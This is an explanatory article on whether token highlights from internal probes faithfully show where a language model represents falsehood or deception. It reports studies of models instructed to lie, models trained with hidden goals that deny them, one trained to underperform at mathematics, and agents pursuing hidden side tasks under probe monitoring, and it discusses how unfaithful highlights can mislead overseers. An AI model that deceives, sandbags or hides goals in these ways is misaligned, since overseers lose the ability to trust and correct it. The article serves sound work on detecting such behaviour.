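# Are Token Highlights from Internal Probes Faithful Explanations or Merely Plausible Ones?

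## How a probe turns activations into coloured tokens

A token highlight is a colour laid over part of a language model's text to mark where a probe, a small classifier that works from the model's internal numbers, finds signs of some property. The property may be falsehood, deception, an invented name or date, or a request for help with a cyberattack, and the display looks much the same in each case, with a few words coloured and the rest plain. Researchers use these displays to check their own probes, and hope that a person overseeing an AI system could use them to find the suspect passage in a long answer quickly. Researchers disagree about whether the coloured words are the places where the model represents falsity or only the words a reader would have picked anyway, and much of that disagreement depends on how the colours are produced.

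The example throughout is the sentence "The capital of France is London." Changing "London" to "Paris" would correct it, and so would changing "France" to "England". Most readers would say the error is in "London", but even in this simple case that is a small judgement.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A token is the unit in which a language model takes in text. Tokens are usually smaller than words (Mueller, 2026, *Words, Morphemes, and Characters*). Byte-pair encoding, a common way to make them, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit until the vocabulary reaches the desired size (University of Washington, *Tokenization* lecture). Common words tend to stay whole and rare ones break into pieces. The example sentence can count as seven tokens: six words and a full stop.

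The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. There are usually 12 to 96 layers or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025) in *Speech and Language Processing*. In each layer, an attention component brings in information from other positions, and a feedforward network then transforms the vector at its own position. Both add their output to the vector. This running total is the residual stream, a way of picturing the model that Jurafsky and Martin take from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The vector at one position and one layer is an activation. Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model used in several probe studies, has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers in each activation. The example sentence has seven tokens, so it produces 560 activations, of which a typical probe uses seven, all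 from the same layer.

Attention in these models is causal, meaning that each position can use only itself and earlier positions. In Jurafsky and Martin's simplified form, the output at position *i* is a weighted sum of the vectors at positions 1 to *i*. The activation at "France" is therefore the same whether the sentence continues with "Paris" or "London", so the colour on "France" cannot reflect the mistake. The activation at "London" can contain information from "capital" and "France", which is why a probe can detect the mistake there. The activation at the full stop can draw on the whole statement.

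### Training a probe

A language model can learn to encode whether statements are true or false just by learning to predict the next word. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* by training a one-layer toy model on text in which true statements appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false, so that separating the two helps predict later words. The model first memorised individual facts. With longer training, it learned to separate true from false linearly, so that the two kinds of statement lay on opposite sides of a flat boundary in the space of activations. A linear probe looks for the direction that crosses such a boundary.

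To train a probe, researchers collect labelled texts, run each one through the language model, save the activations from one fixed layer, and fit the probe so that its output matches the labels. This training does not change the language model. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed in Gemini.

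For a token with activation *h*ᵢ, the score of a linear probe is

*s*ᵢ = *w*·*h*ᵢ + *b*

Here *w* is the probe direction, with one weight for each number in the activation. The product *w*·*h*ᵢ multiplies matching entries and adds the results, and *b* is a constant added to every score.

There are two common ways to find *w*. Logistic regression converts the score into a probability of "false" with the function σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), then adjusts *w* and *b* in small steps to reduce a penalty. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label, so it is largest for confident mistakes. The difference of means computes *w* directly by subtracting the average activation of the true examples from that of the false ones, so *w* = μ_false − μ_true. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, subtract in the opposite order, so a high score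 from their probe means "true". Because the conventions differ, readers need to check the sign before comparing published heatmaps.

Logistic regression and the difference of means can return different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark explain why with a hypothetical case in which the activations also vary along a second feature, whose direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts *w* to cancel the interference from that feature because this separates the training examples more cleanly, while the difference of means stays on the truth direction. In their experiments, the two probes classified statements about equally well. The colours are therefore harder to interpret, because a tilted *w* changes individual token scores while barely changing accuracy.

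Labels usually apply to a whole statement or response, so the training data doesn't show that "London" is the wrong word. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses finer labels. A second language model with web search marked each name, date or citation in long answers as supported or not, and every token inside a marked stretch took that label. Even these labels are coarser than the errors. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final digits are wrong, so Obeso and colleagues trained their probe partly on its highest score within each stretch.

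### One verdict from many scores

When the label covers a whole text, the probe needs a rule, called pooling, to combine many token scores into one prediction. The table gives invented scores for the example sentence, with high values meaning "false". The later columns show the results of applying different conventions to these scores.

| Token | Score | As a probability | Score minus the sentence mean | Attention weight |
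|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | −1.5 | 0.18 | −1.7 | 0.00 |
| capital | −0.8 | 0.31 | −1.0 | 0.00 |
| of | −0.8 | 0.31 | −1.0 | 0.00 |
| France | 0.1 | 0.52 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
| is | −0.1 | 0.48 | −0.3 | 0.00 |
| London | 2.6 | 0.93 | 2.4 | 0.30 |
| . | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.7 | 0.60 |

Mean pooling averages the token scores, which gives 0.2. Maximum pooling takes the highest score, 2.6. Last-token pooling uses only the full stop's score, 1.9. Attention pooling learns two vectors. One produces a weight for each token, with the weights summing to one, and the other produces a value for each token. The sentence's score is the weighted average of these values, which is 1.93 if the values equal the scores in the table. Under each rule, the probe then compares the sentence's score with a threshold. With a threshold of 1, it would flag the sentence under every rule except mean pooling.

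No pooling rule is best for every task. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. Attention and mean pooling were among their best rules, and last-token pooling did poorly throughout, probably because the stakes of a conversation depend on all of it. EleutherAI, a research group, compared mean and last-token pooling on two collections of datasets and found that each rule did better on one of them. Much of this variation seems to come from the structure of the text. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found last-token pooling best for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user who is wrong, but their sycophantic and candid replies followed one template and differed mainly in the final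 word. On long prompts, Kramár and colleagues found that attention pooling raised too many false alarms. They replaced its weighted average with a maximum, so that a long harmless passage would not hide a short harmful one.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it can be high even when the probe misses many positive cases at a strict threshold. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues averaged above 0.91, yet the best of them caught only 43% of high-stakes cases when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms. More fundamentally, an AUROC computed over whole texts doesn't test whether a probe highlights the right tokens. It would be the same if the high scores had fallen on different tokens, as long as the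 texts' pooled scores kept their order.

### From scores to colours

Papers also make different choices when turning scores into colours. Obeso and colleagues convert each score to a probability, shade the token yellow in proportion, and leave anything below 0.4 blank. In the table's example, this would leave "The", "capital" and "of" uncoloured, tint "France" and "is" moderately, and shade "London" and the full stop strongly. With a cut-off of 0.9, only "London" would stay yellow, and the same probe would look far more precise.

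Bajwa and Poesio colour tokens red if they score towards the behaviour and blue if they score away from it. Their interactive tool first subtracts the average score of the tokens under examination. With the table's numbers, this turns "France" from very faintly red to very faintly blue, which hardly matters. But it would also make part of a true sentence such as "The capital of France is Paris" red, because some tokens must score above the average unless all the scores are equal. Red therefore means "above average for this text", which is a weaker claim than "false". Users can hover over a token to see its raw score.

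Some tokens get no colour because the probe's designers chose not to score them. For deception, Bajwa and Poesio score only the assistant's reply, because the instructions before it contain the word "honest" or "deceptive", which would reveal the label. An uncoloured token may therefore have a low score or no score.

An attention probe offers two heatmaps for one verdict, since the weights and the values can each supply the colours. McKenzie and colleagues print both for a prompt containing the word "jammer". The value was high at "jammer", but the weights were highest at "research" and "purposes", and the probe classed the prompt as low-stakes. Colour by value would point to the dangerous word, and colour by weight to the words that outvoted it. (Whether attention weights explain anything is an older quarrel in language processing.)

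### Faithful and plausible

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered most to a model's decision. They call an explanation plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it reflects the model's reasoning process. An explanation can have either quality without the other, so a heatmap can be convincing and still be wrong. They doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, and instead ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input.

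In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) measure plausibility and faithfulness separately. They assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the snippets of text that support the right answer. Agreement with those marks measures plausibility, but DeYoung and colleagues state explicitly that it does not establish whether the model relied on the same snippets. To measure faithfulness, they alter the input and score how the output changes, using two metrics called comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

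Nearly every human annotator would agree with a highlight on "London". The highlight would appear if the probe had found the model's representation of falsity, but also if it had learned to respond to any capital city at the end of a sentence, or to any word that was improbable given the words before it. The coloured sentence looks the same in all three cases, so even a reader who knows that London is not in France cannot tell from the highlight which one applies.

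An overseer who has a hundred long answers to check and reads only the coloured words can be misled by highlights that are plausible but not faithful. Every case the overseer can verify will seem to confirm the highlights, so trust in them will grow. A false statement made of ordinary, probable words may then stay uncoloured, and the overseer will skip it. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

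A faithful highlight can look wrong and be more useful as a result. McKenzie and colleagues wrote a harmless message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit doors, and their probe classed it as high-stakes. When they deleted "emergency", it no longer did. A highlight on that word would look silly to most readers, but it would correctly show that the word caused the probe's mistake.

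The 2020 definitions concern one model and its decision, but a highlight also involves a probe fitted to the model afterwards, and opinions differ on how the probe affects faithfulness. Some consider highlights faithful because the colours come straight from the activations the model uses to compute its next words. Others consider them merely plausible because a probe can colour the expected words by tracking something other than falsity, or something the model never uses. A third view is that the question has no single answer, since a highlight can be faithful to the probe's output but unfaithful to the model's representation or its behaviour.

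## The case that highlights are faithful

Much of the case for token highlights is that, with a mean-pooled linear probe, the token scores behind the colours add up exactly to the probe's output, so nobody has to estimate how much each token mattered. The colours are therefore faithful to the probe, but experiments are needed to test whether they are also faithful to the model. In the most favourable experiments, probe scores change while the text stays the same, and a model's answers change when researchers move its activations along a truth direction.

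### Colours that add up to the verdict

Suppose a linear probe scores *n* tokens and averages the results. Before any conversion to a probability, its verdict *S* is

*S* = (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ)/*n* = *w*·*h̄* + *b*

where *h̄* is the average of the *n* activations. The two expressions are equal because the probe only multiplies by fixed weights and adds a constant, so the averaging can come before or after. Each token contributes exactly *s*ᵢ/*n* to the verdict, with no remainder.

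For "The capital of France is London.", the seven invented scores sum to 1.4 and average to a verdict of 0.2. "London" contributes 0.37, the full stop contributes 0.27, and "The" subtracts 0.21. If the probe averaged only the six tokens other than "London", the verdict would be −0.2, and with a threshold of zero the probe would classify the sentence as true. Anyone who has the token scores can work this out without running the model again. Most heatmaps of neural networks can only estimate a word's share, because the input goes through many nonlinear steps to produce the output.

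Even when a probe's overall score is the average of its token scores, the way a tool displays those scores can hide the result. Converting each token's score to a probability and then averaging can give a different answer from averaging the scores first. If one token scores 10 and nine tokens score −1, the average score is 0.1, which converts to a probability of 0.52, but the average of the ten probabilities is only 0.34. Centring the scores, as Bajwa and Poesio's tool does, is worse because it subtracts the average, which is a mean-pooled probe's overall score. The centred scores sum to zero for every text, so a blatant lie and an honest answer could produce the same highlights.

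The identity does not hold under other pooling rules. Under maximum pooling, the example's verdict of 2.6 comes entirely from "London", and the other six colours contribute nothing. But removing "London" would lower the verdict only to 1.9, because the full stop would then have the highest score.

Under attention pooling, the probe's score of 1.93 is the sum of each token's weight times its value. The full stop contributes 1.14 and "London" 0.78, although "London" has the higher value. Colouring tokens by these products would show how much each one adds to the score, but colouring them by weight or value alone does not. Bajwa and Poesio print the weights for one sycophantic reply, in which the word that echoes the user's mistake receives 0.38 of the total weight. Because weights have no sign, the colour shows where the probe drew its evidence but not whether that evidence raised or lowered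 the score.

If a nonlinear probe puts each activation through a small neural network and then averages the resulting scores, its verdict is still the sum of its token terms. This fails if the nonlinear step mixes tokens. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained two probes that mix tokens, using 152,980 transcripts labelled for knowing falsehoods. One uses the covariance of the activations, meaning how they vary together across tokens, so a token's effect depends on the other tokens. The other is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers, and it has no token scores to colour. When the researchers used the probes to catch AI agents pursuing a hidden side task, both reached an AUROC of 0.98 on Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, against 0.89 for linear probes. On the other larger models, all the designs came within 0.05 of each other. The linear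 probes read only one token, so the comparison doesn't show how a mean-pooled linear probe would have done. Still, a developer who wants the strongest detector may have to give up token colours that sum to the verdict.

The identity guarantees that the highlights account for the probe's output, but not that the probe detects the intended concept. It would also hold for a probe that had learned to detect capital cities.

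### Same words, different colours

Bajwa and Poesio trained their deception probes on pairs of conversations in which the scored text was identical. The system prompt, which sets up a conversation before the user speaks, told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, that it was either an honest or a deceptive assistant. A user then asked for a fact, and the researchers inserted one of 306 true statements as the reply. They cut the statement's last five words so that it could still end truthfully or falsely. In one pair, both replies read "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probes scored only the reply tokens, at layer 12 of 32.

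The colours differ all the same. For one pair that they had kept out of training, Bajwa and Poesio print the token scores under both system prompts, and the same words receive different shades. The additive identity makes the comparison precise. For a mean-pooled linear probe, the gap between the two verdicts is the average over tokens of

*w*·(*h*ᵢ,deceptive − *h*ᵢ,honest)

The constant *b* and anything the two activations share cancel out. What remains must have come from the system prompt through the model's own processing.

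On held-out pairs of the same kind, three of the five probes separated the two conditions perfectly. A harder test used AI Liar, a set of 27 new scenarios that also pairs identical replies with different system prompts. In one, an AI salesperson assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt contains no cotton. The system prompt makes this true in one version and false in the other. The mean-pooled probes reached impressive AUROCs of 0.992 with the difference of means and 0.974 with logistic regression, though on only 54 examples.

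Performance was much worse on Roleplaying, a set of 371 scenarios in which the system prompt stays the same and the honest and deceptive answers use different words. The best probe reached 0.706, and at a threshold allowing 1% false alarms, it caught only 7.8% of the deceptive answers. Bajwa and Poesio point out that this set is further from the training data. They also suspect that the model's size contributed, since a similar probe by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reached 0.964 on the same set with Llama-3.3-70B. Even so, checking a long answer for false passages is more like Roleplaying than the first test, because the context is fixed and the words vary.

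Identical text rules out a probe that responds only to vocabulary, topic or length, or to any capital city at the end of a sentence, because such a probe would give both copies the same score. It doesn't rule out a probe that reacts to improbable words, because a true statement is less expected from an assistant told to deceive. The more serious problem is that every reply token can draw on the system prompt through attention, so the order to deceive can affect the activations even when the word "deceptive" is left out of the scored text. AI Liar has a milder version of this problem. In its T-shirt scenario, only the deceptive prompt promises the AI a high reward for a sale.

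*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) includes a control showing that a probe can score highly on instruction pairs without any lying. In the paper's game, a model receives a secret 0 or 1 and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. For the control, Jayabahu inserted replies that named no value, so none could be a lie. A mean-pooled probe still distinguished honest from deceptive instructions, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when the test and training examples shared rounds of the game, and between 0.66 and 0.95 when both the rounds and the wordings were new.

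A defender can reply that a model instructed to deceive may form an intention that affects its whole reply, including the harmless words. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) take this view in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They conclude that instruction pairs capture deceptive intent rather than particular content, and they think this explains why the choice of prompts accounts for 70.6% of the variance in probe performance. But a probe that only registered the instruction would also be sensitive to the prompts. The training pairs cannot separate the instruction from the supposed intent because the two always occur together.

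Cases in which the model disobeys a deceptive instruction could show whether the probe detects the instruction or the intent to deceive. Jayabahu let the model generate its own answers under the deceptive instruction and checked whether the probe ranked its actual lies above its honest answers. Only two of the five instruction wordings produced enough of both. The AUROCs were 0.607 and 0.080, so under the second wording the probe nearly always ranked the honest answers as more deceptive. These results are weak evidence that the probe detects the instruction rather than the intent, since they come from two wordings in one artificial game.

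Holding the system prompt fixed also separates the two. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther, then placed both the truthful answer and the character's answer under the same character prompt. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, much like the deception probes above, had an AUROC of 0.438, down from 0.862 when the system prompt revealed the label.

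Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on simple true and false statements, including some where the system prompt demanded the wrong answer. It scored 0.976 under the shared prompt. This supports the view that activations carry a usable signal of falsity, since better training data recovered it. But the new probe reads only the marker at the end of the model's turn, so it can classify the turn as a whole but can't highlight individual tokens.

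The most striking evidence that probes respond to a model's internal state comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who compared two models that deny having the same hidden goal. Researchers had trained only one to pursue that goal, so its denials were lies and the other model's were true. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and no reader could have identified the lies from the text alone. The transformer probe separated the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

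A prompt telling the model to lie can't explain this result, but the extra training might have shifted one model's activations in some unrelated way. Comparisons within a single model partly address this concern. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained or obtained eight models with hidden goals and asked each one about goals it had and goals it lacked. For five of the eight, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997. The weakest result was 0.63, for a model trained to underperform at mathematics, and the researchers argue that this model may not have believed it had the goal in that context.

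The researchers obtain these scores by appending a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", inserting an answer, and applying the probe to that final exchange. The best evidence that a probe can detect a lie in a model's state therefore gives limited support for highlights, because this probe produces no token scores and does not score the lie where it occurs.

### Moving activations to change answers

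A probe could detect a real signal of falsity that the model never uses. The classic way to check is an intervention, in which researchers change the activation, let the model continue, and see whether its answer changes.

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark used a procedure called patching on LLaMA-2, an older family of Meta models. They gave the model two statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They also ran the prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved the activations from that run. Then they ran the Chicago prompt again, replaced the activation at one position and one layer with its Toronto counterpart, and let the model compute the rest. For each replacement, they recorded log *P*(TRUE) − log *P*(FALSE).

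Most replacements had little effect. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the influential ones fell into three groups of positions. Activations at the city name probably represented the city. Those at the end of the prompt already encoded the answer, since decoding them directly gave words like "true". The third group covered the statement's last word and its punctuation, and Marks and Tegmark proposed that the model stores the truth of the statement there.

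They tested the proposal by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations. They took directions from probes trained on one topic and added them to this last group of activations while the model judged statements about another topic, the meanings of Spanish words. They scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own measure, it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. With *D* = *P*(TRUE) − *P*(FALSE), they measured the effect as

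(*D*_steered − *D*_false)/(*D*_true − *D*_false)

A value of 0 means the intervention had no effect, and a value of 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The opposite test subtracts the direction from true statements and swaps the roles of true and false in the formula. The table gives some of the results.

| Training text | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
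|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

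These effects are large, and they carry over to a topic the probes were not trained on. However, the directions in the last two rows came from text with no truth value, whose final token was either the most likely continuation or the 100th most likely. One of them still moved the 13B model 70% of the way from FALSE to TRUE. Marks and Tegmark suggest this is because truth and probability correlate at 0.95 among the Spanish statements. Some of the effect attributed to truth may therefore be due to probability, although the best truth directions had larger effects.

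The choice of direction also affected answers more than detection accuracy would suggest. The two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but in the 13B model, when the probes were trained on cities, the difference of means moved answers several times as far as logistic regression did. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar difference in free-form answers in *Inference-Time Intervention*, where they shifted the outputs of selected attention components while LLaMA-7B answered questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of truthful answers rose from 31.6% to 32.3% with a random direction, 36.3% with the probe's weight vector and 45.1% with the difference of means.

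Bajwa and Poesio later compared detecting and steering within one pipeline, across three behaviours. To steer, they scaled each direction so that one unit equals the gap between the class averages, then added it at five neighbouring layers. They then showed the model a transcript that did not contain the behaviour and asked whether the behaviour was present. They measured the effect as above, with YES and NO in place of TRUE and FALSE. The table shows results on new data for the three probes that they both tested and steered with, at a steering strength of two units.

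| Behaviour | Direction | Detection AUROC | Steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception (Roleplaying) | Logistic regression, mean | 0.706 | 0.04 |
| | Difference of means, mean | 0.654 | 0.35 |
| | Attention probe | 0.657 | 0.21 |
| High stakes | Logistic regression, mean | 0.774 | 0.32 |
| | Difference of means, mean | 0.737 | 1.34 |
| | Attention probe | 0.755 | 0.68 |
| Sycophancy | Logistic regression, mean | 0.825 | within 0.07 of zero |
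| | Difference of means, mean | 0.802 | 0.40 |
| | Attention probe | 0.861 | 0.77 |

For deception and high stakes, the direction that detects best is the worst for steering, but for sycophancy, the best of these three probes at detection is also the best for steering. A difference-of-means probe on the last token detected sycophancy even better, at 0.879, but Bajwa and Poesio didn't steer with it. The comparison slightly favours the difference of means, because they used it to choose the layers for both tasks.

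Steering also changed the model's written replies far less than its YES or NO answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the steered replies for deceptiveness from 1 to 10. On Roleplaying, the unsteered average was 6.7, and no direction at any strength moved it by more than 1.3 points. Nobody checked these ratings against human ones. If they are roughly right, the directions can change how the model describes a deceptive transcript while barely affecting whether it deceives.

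Jayabahu found another good detector that steered poorly. One direction, fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals, recovered the secret value better than a direction fitted on allies alone. Adding the better detector to a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals moved its rate of truthful answers only between 0.37 and 0.52 on rounds where the secret was 1. Adding the worse detector moved it between 0.16 and 0.93. Since each direction was added in the same way on every round, even the larger effect could be a bias towards answering "1" rather than a change in how the model handles truth.

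*Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on AI misalignment, sensibly argues that a feature that fails to steer may still be good for detection, but that the failure weakens any claim that the model's behaviour depends on that feature. This caveat applies to the printed heatmaps, where Bajwa and Poesio colour their deception pair with the mean-pooled logistic regression direction, which did best at detecting deception on new data but had almost no steering effect there. Colours from the difference of means would have more causal evidence behind them, but that direction's AUROC on Roleplaying is 0.05 lower.

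## The case that highlights are merely plausible

A highlight can match a probe's arithmetic exactly even when many other highlights would fit the same verdict. Sceptics argue that if those alternatives are very different, the highlight shown doesn't establish which words mattered, however sensible it looks. Researchers in language processing debated this in 2019 about highlights based on attention weights, and much of what they found also applies to probes.

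### The dispute over attention weights

The models in that dispute were small. A recurrent network called a BiLSTM read a text in both directions and produced a vector for each word. An attention layer then gave each word a weight, with the weights summing to one. The model used the weighted average of the vectors to classify the text. Papers often showed the weights as a heatmap and presented the darkest words as the reason for the prediction.

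Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their texts included film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions.

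To check the agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by two other measures. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's input, and leave-one-out measures how far the output moves when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Between attention and gradients, the average τ ranged from 0.08, on posts about hockey or baseball, to 0.47, on discharge summaries of patients without diabetes. The results for attention and leave-one-out were similar. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention, so noise in the rankings probably doesn't fully explain attention's low agreement with them.

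Agreement was much higher, between 0.48 and 0.84, when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word alone. They suspect that the BiLSTM's agreement was lower because its vector for one word can contain information from all the others, as a language model's activations can.

For the second test, they held the word vectors fixed and changed only the weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the output, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals, while letting the output change by at most 0.01 in classification and 0.05 in question answering. For many texts, they found weights that differed from the originals by nearly the maximum possible amount. In a negative film review containing the words "what a waste of time", the original weights favoured "waste"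 and the alternative weights favoured "was". The model gave the review a score of 0.01 with either set of weights. Only "waste" looks like an explanation, but the model's output gives no reason to prefer it over "was".

Diabetes was an exception. When a summary indicated the disease, moving the weights changed the prediction, probably because a few words were almost enough to identify diabetes.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but objected to how Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights. The search treated each text separately, whereas a real model computes its weights for every text with the same parameters. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so it is not very surprising that the search succeeded when it could adjust 179 weights and had to keep only one output unchanged.

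Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second model, an adversary, to copy the first model's predictions across the dataset while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

TVD(*ŷ*ₐ, *ŷ*_b) − *λ* KL(*α*ₐ ‖ *α*_b)

The first term is the distance between the two models' predictions, the second is the distance between their attention weights, and *λ* sets the trade-off. Such adversaries exist. On film reviews, one adversary's weights differed from the original's by more than half the maximum possible amount, yet its predictions differed by only 0.014 on average and it classified just as well. However, the weights could not be moved as far from the original's as in the text-by-text search, and Wiegreffe and Pinter call the earlier result a considerable exaggeration.

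They also tested whether the original weights were better than the adversary's. They fixed each set of weights in a simple network that processes one word at a time, then trained the rest of the network to do the task. The table gives the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences from reviews | Full film reviews |
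|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the second network most, except on anaemia, where the adversary's weights had stayed closer to them. On both kinds of review, the adversary's weights were worse than weighting every word equally. This is good evidence that trained attention picks out informative words. It is weaker evidence about why the first model made its prediction, since a word can be informative to a second network without having determined the first one's output.

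Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected on philosophical grounds that "Existence does not entail exclusivity." They argue that attention weights offer one possible explanation of a prediction, so finding a second doesn't refute the first. This defence works well for explanations that only have to be plausible, but they concede that the adversarial attention weights give anyone seeking the one faithful account a reason to hesitate.

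A year later, Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found why the weights could vary so freely. The last layer of these models is linear, so a text's score is the weighted sum of the scores the layer would give each word's vector alone. In an ordinary BiLSTM, most of these single-word scores were close to the score for the whole text, even at neutral words, so moving weight from one word to another hardly changed the text's score.

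Tutek and Šnajder then added a training penalty that kept each word's vector close to its input. On film reviews, shuffling the weights now lowered F1 by 43.3 points, up from 13.4, while F1 with unshuffled weights fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. The predictions now depended more on the weights, although Tutek and Šnajder don't consider the remedy foolproof.

Nobody in this dispute showed that attention weights are meaningless, but a large weight is not, on its own, evidence that a word mattered. A later paper, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), similarly treats a plain average of a language model's attention weights as an unreliable guide to which earlier tokens influenced its output. Its method instead uses the measured effects of removing tokens to learn how to combine the weights. The combined weights are about as reliable as methods that remove tokens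 many times for each new text.

### The same freedom in attention probes

An attention probe repeats the last step of those older models on a language model's activations. In the simplest version, the verdict is

*S* = Σᵢ *α*ᵢ(*v*·*h*ᵢ), where *α*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*h*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*h*ⱼ)

Here the vector *q* produces the weights and the vector *v* produces the values. Kramár and colleagues use several such heads, each with its own *q* and *v*, and add the results. This is the same kind of sum that Tutek and Šnajder analysed, so here too the weights can change without changing the verdict. Moving *δ* of weight from one token to another changes the verdict by *δ* times the difference between their values, so the verdict stays the same if the values are equal.

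Suppose "London" and the full stop in "The capital of France is London." both have a value of 2.0, and all the weight falls on three tokens.

| Token | Value | First set of weights | Second set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| London | 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| . | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Verdict | | 1.81 | 1.81 |

The first heatmap would look right to almost any reader and the second would look broken, yet the verdicts are identical. The verdicts can match even when the tokens' values differ. With the values used earlier (0.1 for "France", 2.6 for "London" and 1.9 for the full stop), weights of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 gave a verdict of 1.93. Weights of about 0.27, 0.73 and 0 give the same verdict. In a seven-token sentence, the weights have to satisfy only two equations, one for their sum and one for the verdict, so five of the seven can vary within limits.

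A high weight can also land on a token that supplies almost none of the score. If the full stop has a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.05, while "London" has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 6, then "London" supplies 1.8 of the 1.835 total. Colouring the tokens by weight would still highlight the full stop most strongly. The full stop does lower the score, since without it all the weight would go to "London" and the score would be 6, but readers rarely take a highlight to mean that.

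Colouring each token by its weight times its value is better, but the result depends on where zero is set. Subtracting 1.6 from every value and from the threshold leaves every classification unchanged, because the weights sum to one. However, it can change which token contributes most. In the earlier example, the full stop contributed 1.14 and "London" 0.78, but after the subtraction they contribute 0.18 and 0.30. Mean pooling avoids this problem because the subtraction lowers every token's contribution equally.

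Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here. A trained probe uses one *q* for every text, so its weights can't be set separately for each sentence. Training the same probe from several random starting points and comparing the colours would show how much the weights vary in practice. Bajwa and Poesio train three copies of their attention probe but print the average of the three sets of weights, which hides any disagreement. Kramár and colleagues found that probes from different starting points varied enough in accuracy to make it worth training many and keeping the best, but this is only weak evidence that the colours are unstable.

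Another of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests is easy to apply to attention probes. They replaced learned attention with equal weights, found almost no loss in performance on two news datasets, and excluded both from the debate because attention can't be the explanation if the model doesn't need it. A mean-pooled probe is an attention probe with equal weights. When EleutherAI's *attention probes* compared the two, a probe with one attention head had mixed results against mean pooling. Eight heads usually did better, but they produce eight heatmaps to interpret, and the weights spread out more evenly as heads are added. EleutherAI describes the patterns as only "sometimes illuminating", as when a probe on short biographies attended to gendered words. Its probes also learn a preference for early or late positions, so a token's weight may partly reflect its position.

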